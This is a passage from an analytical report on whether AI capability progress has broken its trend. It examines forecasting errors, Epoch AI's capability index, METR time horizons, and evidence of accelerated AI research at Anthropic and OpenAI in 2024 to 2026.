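The argument fails for a forecaster who extrapolated the trend, because the second bracket is then zero and the whole miss is a departure from the trend. But few forecasters work mechanically. Of the 33 explanations that accompanied the revenue forecasts in AI Digest's survey, 22 were vague, such as a plan to "extrapolate previous trends" that didn't say which. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, respondents who relied on past rates of improvement still made different forecasts. Some other respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the highest that Epoch AI thinks the tasks allow.

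Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a January 2026 forecast of time horizons that looked too low by March, even though it started from the trend. In January, the record was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster, who now works at METR, raised this to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

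Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The long-run trend, which doubles every seven months, gives 6.3 hours for that date, and a steady path towards the forecast of 24 hours gives 6.6. The actual result was 5.4 hours above the forecast path and 5.7 hours above the trend. Because the forecast path was itself 0.3 hours above the trend, on these figures the surprise came entirely from progress running ahead of the trend, not from a forecast below it.

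Two things weaken that conclusion. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. At that pace, the expected time horizon was 8 hours, only 4 hours below the measurement for Opus 4.6. That measurement was also very uncertain, because only 19 of the software tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both trend values. The forecaster had good reasons to expect more than 24 hours by December, since Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 tasks at least some of the time. But the February result alone can't show that the time horizon had risen above its recent trend.

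A forecast error that suddenly grows is better evidence of a discontinuity than one that stays the same. Suppose a forecaster uses the same method for four years, and the outcome is always about 1.25 times the forecast. In the fifth year, it is twice the forecast. The forecaster's usual error explains a factor of 1.25, which leaves a factor of 1.6 unexplained. A trend break is a good candidate explanation, but on a test scored from 0% to 100%, so is the steep middle of the S-shaped curve. This comparison requires a track record, so it can't be made for the large miss on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. That miss came in the first year of Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest, when nobody knew those forecasters' usual error on such questions.

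A run of surprises is stronger evidence if the forecaster learns from each one. The Redwood Research post describes Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 as significantly better than expected, but does not treat this alone as strong evidence, because ordinary variation will make some models fairly large jumps. It describes a further revision of expectations after Opus 4.6 beat them again. In the doubling example, by contrast, the forecaster never changes the rule and so is surprised every year by the same smooth curve. After the first miss, the later ones are almost certain with or without a jump, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

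Surprise among insiders is also more informative than surprise among outsiders. Staff at an AI company know its computing budget and have used its unreleased models, so steady progress is less likely to surprise them. But they are also more likely to see a jump coming. The table shows how these differences change the estimate of someone who initially gives a jump a 10% chance, with all probabilities invented for illustration.

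| Observation | Probability if progress jumped | Probability if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | New belief in a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome surprises the public | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| The outcome surprises typical forecasters | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| The outcome surprises insiders | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 22% |
| The outcome exceeds the 90th percentile of a sound extrapolation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% |

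Insiders' lack of surprise is harder to interpret. Leaders of AI companies, who have the best data, have recently expected slightly more progress than occurred, so progress did not exceed their expectations as a jump might have. But they may have foreseen a jump, and they also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress.

Surprise is good evidence of a trend break when the forecaster started from current data, extended a stated trend on a suitable scale, and gave a range that had proved reliable before, but the result fell well outside it. Such a forecast is hardly different from a mechanical extrapolation.

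### Comparing each forecast with a mechanical extrapolation

Researchers can correct for this by calculating that extrapolation directly. For each forecast, they take only the results available on the day it was made, choose the scale and type of curve without looking at the outcome, and extend the trend to the target date. Once the outcome is known, they can split the forecast's error into the gap between the forecast and the extrapolation and the gap between the extrapolation and the outcome.

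Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolations of the costs of 53 technologies. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the data from before each date, and compared them with what happened next. Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average yearly change for each year ahead.

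A random walk differs from a line fitted through all the data because its shocks accumulate. After an unusually good year, the fitted line predicts a return towards the old level, while the random walk continues from the new one. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better, especially over short periods.

The accumulated shocks also determine how far from the extrapolation a result must be before it is unusual. If the average change comes from m past years and the shocks have a standard deviation of K, the standard deviation of the forecast error τ years ahead is

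K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term under the root comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated pace. If an AI index has four yearly changes on record and K is 4 points, the standard deviation of the error is 4.5 points one year ahead and 9.2 points three years ahead. A result 8 points above the extrapolation is therefore fairly unusual after one year but unremarkable after three. Because the record is so short, K is itself uncertain, and the true range is wider than the formula gives.

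Trends did break in Farmer and Lafond's data, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make extrapolation useless. They propose their method as a benchmark for other forecasts and recommend using it alongside expert opinion. Another way to extrapolate is to use experience curves, which relate a technology's cost to how much of it the world has produced. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues, in which extrapolating these curves predicted energy costs more accurately than experts did.

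Applied to AI revenue in 2025, the method suggests a real departure from the trend. Many respondents said revenue had been growing by a factor of two to three each year, so the extrapolation is at most $19.2 billion, which is triple the correct starting figure. The median forecast was $14.4 billion too low. It fell $3.2 billion short of this extrapolation, and actual revenue exceeded the extrapolation by the other $11.2 billion. This result is only as reliable as the respondents' figure for past growth. If revenue had in fact been growing nearly fivefold a year, the trend would account for the whole outcome.

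*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and so can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. This is a serious fault in a forecast and a reason to keep asking experts, who may know that a breakthrough is coming. But it is an advantage when checking afterwards for a discontinuity, because a jump would not stand out against an extrapolation that had already allowed for it.

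Researchers can also publish the extrapolation in advance, so that nobody can choose the trend after seeing the result. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that their combined ability score would rise by 0.55 units a year, which implies a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028. They warned that the forecast could be too low if AI began to speed up AI research. A much larger gain by that date would be evidence of a trend break on their scale, even if every expert had predicted it.

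## The change of pace in 2024

Two broad measures of AI ability have risen faster since 2024 than before: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. This is the best-documented trend break in AI so far, but its size, date and cause are less certain.

### How much faster progress became

Epoch AI examined the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record on release. It fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. In the best fit, the frontier rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

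Epoch AI then repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, in which some models appear several times and others not at all. The table gives the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

| | Low end | Best fit | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 6 | 8.3 | 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 13 | 15.5 | 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.3 times | 1.85 times | 3.1 times |
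| Date of the break | March 2023 | April 2024 | August 2024 |

The old pace is the least certain of these numbers. Only six of the record-setting models came out before the break, and few benchmarks cover them. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, but Epoch AI's interval for it runs from 115 to 133. The early record also rose very unevenly, gaining about 22 points between December 2021 and March 2023, then only 1.5 points in the following thirteen months. The old pace of 8.3 points a year averages these two periods, so the same scores could also describe fast progress with a slow year in the middle. The earliest scores are too uncertain to rule this out.

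METR's time horizons also began growing faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the source of the seven-month doubling time, already noted a possible acceleration since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
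|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The three periods overlap. The figure for the period starting in 2019 includes the fast recent years, so the contrast with the years before 2023 is larger than it appears in the table. METR did not retest the oldest models and used their old estimates in its long-run figure for the new tasks.

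Changing the tasks alone shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Both sets of tasks show a speed-up, but its size depends on which set METR uses.

The date of the change in pace is also uncertain. When Epoch AI looked for a break in METR's data, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, six months after the break in the ECI. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used METR's original estimates to put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. On those figures, most of the speed-up came in 2025.

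METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives the earlier plot's doubling time as four months, close to METR's figure of 131 days.

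### Testing two lines against one

Two lines that can bend anywhere will always fit past data at least as well as one straight line, so a better fit alone proves nothing. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each extra parameter. Two common scores, for which lower is better, are

AIC = misfit + 2k and BIC = misfit + k × ln(n)

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and the misfit is −2 times the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Epoch AI counted two parameters for the single line and four for the pair of lines. With 17 models, the two extra parameters cost 4 points on the AIC and 5.7 on the BIC. The second line reduced the misfit by about 9 points, which more than paid for them. The AIC fell from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0.

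Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC into a likelihood ratio of 5.7 in favour of two lines over one. If one line and two lines were equally likely beforehand, this ratio gives two lines a probability of about 85%. In the resampled data, two lines had the better AIC about 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time.

This test used a single straight line as its only comparison. A smooth curve that gets steadily steeper might also have fit better than that line, and Epoch AI acknowledged in its April 2026 report that it had not tried one.

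### Why the April test predicts later models

One objection to adding smooth curves to the comparison is that, with enough freedom in choosing the curve, someone can always fit one to the results afterwards and claim there was no discontinuity.

An invented example shows how prediction deals with this. Suppose the best score in four successive years is 10, 21, 29 and 41. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers and passes exactly through all four points, while the best straight line misses each of them slightly. Extended to the fifth year, the cubic predicts 64 and the line predicts 50.5. If the actual score is 50, the cubic is off by 14 points and the line by half a point. The cubic had followed accidental wobbles in the data that didn't continue. A curve drawn to explain away a break can also miss later scores if its shape is wrong, because those scores weren't used to draw it.

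Epoch AI ran the test in these steps:

1. It chose four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.
2. It chose eight candidate curves. One was a single straight line, one was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five were smooth curves that steepen at different rates. The steepest of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.
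3. It fitted each curve only to models released before a cutoff date. The earliest cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.
4. It used the fitted curve to predict the scores of later models and calculated the typical error. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on the six months after each cutoff.
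5. It moved the cutoff forward by one data point, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. The curve with the lowest average error won.
6. It removed small parts of the data to see whether the winner changed. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. One version used only record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used daily values of the record.

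On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best overall. Reasoning models showed a jump on these measures and also improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration. But that index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little for a reliable test.

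The test was not completely blind, because Epoch AI drew up its candidate curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived in 2024, and designed one of the curves around that event. Holding back data protects against choosing a curve that fits noise, but it doesn't stop hindsight from influencing which curves are tested.

### A break or a bend

On each of the three measures, several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it did so abruptly or gradually.

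If the trend broke, progress should continue at the new, faster pace, but if it is bending upward, the pace should keep rising. METR tested one upward-bending curve, a hyperbola, on its own data from 2019 to March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted much better. The data end only a few months after the supposed break, so they include little of the faster period.

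In an analysis of later ECI scores, using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier for reasoning models had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The scores show almost no further acceleration during that period. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

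If the pace had instead been increasing steadily since 2021, the rise from 8.3 points a year before April 2024 to 15.5 afterwards would mean that the pace went up by roughly 3.6 points a year every year. It would then have been about 18 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which would have put Fable 5 at about 165. Fable 5's measured score of 162.5 is closer to what a break predicts, but the interval around it, 159 to 166, includes both predictions, so these scores favour a break only slightly.

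### GPT-5 and the old pace

A trend break can be large whatever forecasters expected, and GPT-5 is an example. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127 in April 2024, and at the old pace of 8.3 points a year the frontier would have reached about 138 by August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150, which is 12 points above the old trend, or about 1.4 years of progress at that pace.

Nobody registered a forecast of the index in April 2024 because it didn't exist yet, so the forecasts in the table are invented. The last two columns add up to the amount by which each forecast missed.

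| Forecast for August 2025 | Miss | GPT-5 − old trend | Old trend − forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 138 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 148 | 2 | 12 | −10 |
| 155 | −5 | 12 | −17 |

A forecaster who predicted 155 would have found GPT-5 disappointing, although it was far above the old trend. Something similar happened with time horizons. Before GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but that there had been no very large jumps.

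The 12-point gap depends on the starting model. GPT-4 Turbo came at the end of the slow year, so extending the old pace from there gives a low forecast. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives a forecast of 146 for August 2025, only 4 points below GPT-5. Someone forecasting in April 2024 would normally have started from the latest record, so 12 points is a natural measure of that person's error, but it probably overstates how far AI had departed from its longer trend.

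The answer also depends on which trend counts as the earlier one. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 150.1 on the day GPT-5 came out, and GPT-5 scored a tenth of a point below it. The break had already happened, and GPT-5 continued the faster trend.

### What caused the speed-up

The usual explanation for the change of pace is reasoning models. In 2024, developers began to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind these models, and to use more computing power for long written reasoning. Epoch AI points out that these changes overlapped within a few months, so a curve fitted to release dates can't separate their effects.

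*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks from different fields to measure how well models answer when they may not write any reasoning first. Under this restriction, models such as GPT-5.5 have a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, and that horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, which suggests that written reasoning is important to the faster trend. But written reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the tasks differ from METR's and because, even before reasoning models existed, METR's doubling time was less than a year.

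The dates seem to count against the explanation. The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's best estimate of the break and a few weeks after the end of its 90% range.

Part of this mismatch comes from the method. Epoch AI's first analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not represent a jump. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster than before, the steeper line in such a fit has to start earlier to reach the higher scores. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 on the day o1 was released, 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which was at 132.6. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, we should therefore expect the first method to estimate a break several months before the first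 reasoning model was released.

The jump was not obvious at first. The o1-mini model scored 136.6, within the 90% range of about 127 to 138 that Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models gives for that date. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, above the top of the range, which was then 139.

Non-reasoning models also improved faster in 2024, which is harder to explain. Their record score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose by 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5, almost twice Epoch AI's average pace for such models. More than 3 of those points came before o1 was released. The scores are uncertain by several points, so this early part of the rise could be noise. If it is real, something besides long written reasoning was already helping. Developers may have used reinforcement learning or better training data in ordinary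 models first, but the release dates and scores aren't enough to confirm that.

### Gains concentrated in mathematics and programming

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

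WeirdML is only partly consistent with this account. Its tasks also involve programming, and a computer scores them, but its index did not accelerate. Epoch AI suggests that the restrictions matter, because recent training has not focused on settings where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If so, the speed-up does not extend to all tasks a computer can check, and is strongest where models can work at length, use tools and correct their mistakes.

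METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weak at such tasks in 2026. Finding out whether progress on these tasks sped up in 2024 would require older models' scores on the same tasks. METR has found similar long-run exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, but this doesn't establish that progress in all of them sped up at the same time.

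### Whether the measurements could be misleading

A small gain in ability could have looked like a large gain in time horizon during 2024, when, by METR's original estimates, the record rose from under 10 minutes to about 40. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks which take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

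This problem seems not to have distorted METR's published figures, though only by accident. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which smooths over the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's underlying ability without that assumption and rescaled the results, they got almost exactly METR's published horizons. The speed-up in those horizons is therefore also a speed-up in estimated ability on METR's tasks.

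Errors in the human times are another possible cause. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

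ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would change the slope. These people would have finished faster than typical professionals, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short and METR would have underestimated the newest models most. The true speed-up would then be larger than the measured one.

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both use many of the same models, rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, and convert success rates into ability with an S-shaped curve. If developers began in 2024 to train models on problems that closely resemble such tests, both measures would rise faster even if ability on other work did not. That would explain the steady WeirdML index, but the index could also be steady because WeirdML's restrictions kept reasoning models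 from showing a real improvement. Testing the same old and new models on tasks that developers had not trained for, with enough time and tools to work properly, would help distinguish these explanations.

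## Possible trend breaks at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

The change of pace in 2024 appears in scores that combine models from many developers. Two newer sets of figures, each covering one company, also show possible trend breaks. Anthropic's figures are scores on the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The AECI uses internal as well as public benchmarks and covers unreleased models, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public index. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict unseen code after the first stage of training.

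### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. A straight line fitted to the AECI scores of Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line. At that pace, the extra 5.8 points would have taken about five months (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

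An outside analysis described the same release as over eight months of progress in two. The old trend would have produced two of those months anyway, so the jump is about six and a half months. Anthropic's own line gives about seven months of progress in two, also counting the two months expected from the old trend.

The remaining difference comes from how Anthropic estimated the slope. Anthropic calculated how much its pace increased if the trend bent at a particular model. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times, and multiplying two months by 4.28 gives the figure of over eight months. But the steep part of that line covers only two months and ends in a single model. A 6-point jump adds 36 points a year to the slope if spread over two months, but only 12 if spread over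 six. The slope after a jump is therefore not very informative until more models have come out.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about 1.0 point above the old trend line, or less than a month of progress. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't change the frontier, but its score suggests that whatever raised Mythos Preview's score had not raised those of Anthropic's other models. One possible cause is size, because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. A developer that trains an unusually large model can reach a score early, while its next model of the usual size scores on the old trend line. Anthropic attributed the gains to its human researchers' work but gave no details.

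Nine days is also too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much in developing Opus 4.7, even if Anthropic's staff had used it for some time before the announcement. The April results therefore fit a one-off jump, but they could not rule out the start of a faster trend.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, investigated this question from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to Anthropic's internal data. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR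 neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Even the missing evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

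METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is the AECI, on which METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

| Estimate of the new pace | Multiple of the old pace | Lead over the old trend after one year |
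|---|---|---|
| Lowest among METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | about 1 month |
| Low end of the 95% confidence interval | 1.5 | 6 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 11 months |
| High end of the 95% confidence interval | 2.8 | 22 months |
| Highest among METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 23 months |

If METR's choices in the main analysis are right, the confidence interval leaves little doubt that the pace increased. The alternative analyses weaken that conclusion, because 1.1 times the old pace is hardly a change.

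When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports METR's warning that Anthropic's own models may have become overfitted to benchmarks, improving more on the tests than on other work.

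### Why a jump alone does not fit

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace. METR's graph also includes unreleased models, which rule out that reading. Brinsa explains that METR could date these models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz reports that adding them raised an earlier estimate of the new pace from about 1.7 times the old pace to 1.9 times.

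The table illustrates why the later models matter. It assumes the old pace was 15 AECI points a year, close to the figures in Anthropic's own analyses, and gives the lead over the old trend, in points, that each of three accounts implies.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 6 points in April, then the old pace | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
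| Jump of 6 points in April, then 1.63 times the old pace | 0 | 6 | 8.4 | 10.7 |

In April, all three accounts imply a lead of 6 or 7 points, so Mythos Preview alone was not enough to tell them apart. If there had been only a jump, the lead would have stopped growing, and by October it would have been less than half as large as METR's faster pace implies.

The account in the bottom row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, but the 6-point jump is only an illustration. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, matched the data quite well. Because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and training its successors takes months, dprkay also tried delaying the change in pace until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview.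 This gave 1.69 times the old pace.

In the table, dprkay's account and METR's differ by less than 3 points in October. dprkay says the error bars on the scores are very big and the whole pattern could be noise. The published graph is therefore good evidence against a jump alone, but poor evidence for choosing between a change of pace and a jump with a smaller change of pace. dprkay guesses that the pace is now about twice the old one, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. If so, progress has sped up gradually instead of in a single break.

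dprkay's results also depend on which models go into the fit. Without the Mythos models, the remaining line rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The lower line would soon cross the higher one, so at least one of these slopes has to change. dprkay suggests that the Opus models were catching up because Anthropic could now train them on the outputs of Mythos, a method called distillation. That would make 34.8 a temporary pace. dprkay considers this only a partial explanation, because Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line.

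### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. The pace rose by 0.9 times its old value, so if the 80% refers to this increase, AI contributed about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace.

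The evidence for this share is much weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. EconoTimes reports that METR found nothing decisive about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. By dprkay's count, METR's assessment quotes eleven researchers. One called hiring the most important factor, and a second ranked it in the top two. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

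METR ruled out one explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. A larger model could still have caused a jump because, as dprkay points out, Mythos Preview could have been on the existing compute trend while Opus 4.7 was below it.

In informal Slack polls in October, some employees estimated that AI had sped up their work by as much as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because people had hardly thought about them. Faster work doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, since researchers still have to wait for computing power. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that making staff four times as productive would raise the overall pace of progress by about 1.75 times, while Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40 times. A fraction of the gains that employees reported could explain most of the speed-up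 if Greenblatt is right, but even the full 12 times would not be enough if Anthropic is.

The timing also limits how much of the speed-up AI can explain. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, half a year before the announcement of Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview can't have started it. dprkay notes that a fit with an earlier start to the acceleration requires Opus 4.5 to have caused it with little delay. METR judged that factors unrelated to AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. The most plausible account is that other causes started the speed-up and AI later did much to sustain it, but there is little public evidence for AI's later role.

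Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa reports that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of 2. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

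The assessment surprised many observers. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Mowshowitz had already expected something like METR's result and changed few of his own opinions, but the size of the trend break does not depend on what observers expected.

### One speed-up per company

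nostalgebraist has a different explanation, which doesn't require AI assistance. Responding to METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist divided the public ECI scores by company and found that the industry's change of pace in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, which carried it past its competitors, so for a while the industry's record was nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores show no such speed-up in 2024.

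Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in the scores of its released models. Its pace had been slightly higher than OpenAI's before either company sped up, and was slightly higher again after both had, so Anthropic caught up and took the lead. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, about a year apart, and the two doublings do not amount to a fourfold increase in the industry's pace.

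Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to coding agents, because the agents were not yet good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's similar speed-up should have a different cause. Both companies may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI.

Several findings fit this explanation. METR's estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers, as expected if Anthropic was partly repeating an earlier speed-up by others. METR also suspected that causes unrelated to AI had an effect in late 2025. Epoch AI's record for released reasoning models rose at a nearly constant pace from September 2024 to June 2026, with no second acceleration when Anthropic sped up.

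Two speed-ups of the same size can have different causes, and nostalgebraist describes the public data as sparse and noisy. METR had access to internal training data that might show whether reinforcement learning was the cause, and it still guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the current acceleration. The redacted evidence may explain that guess.

Later scores should help show whether Anthropic's faster pace came from a single, delayed gain from reinforcement learning or mainly from AI assistance. If it was a single gain, the pace should stay roughly constant after the break, as OpenAI's did. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assisting models improve. Anthropic now also sets the industry's record, so if it keeps up twice its old pace, that record should soon begin to rise faster too.

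### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, their error in predicting unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Each model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is

loss = −(average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next

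A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". The perplexity here is 2, which means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

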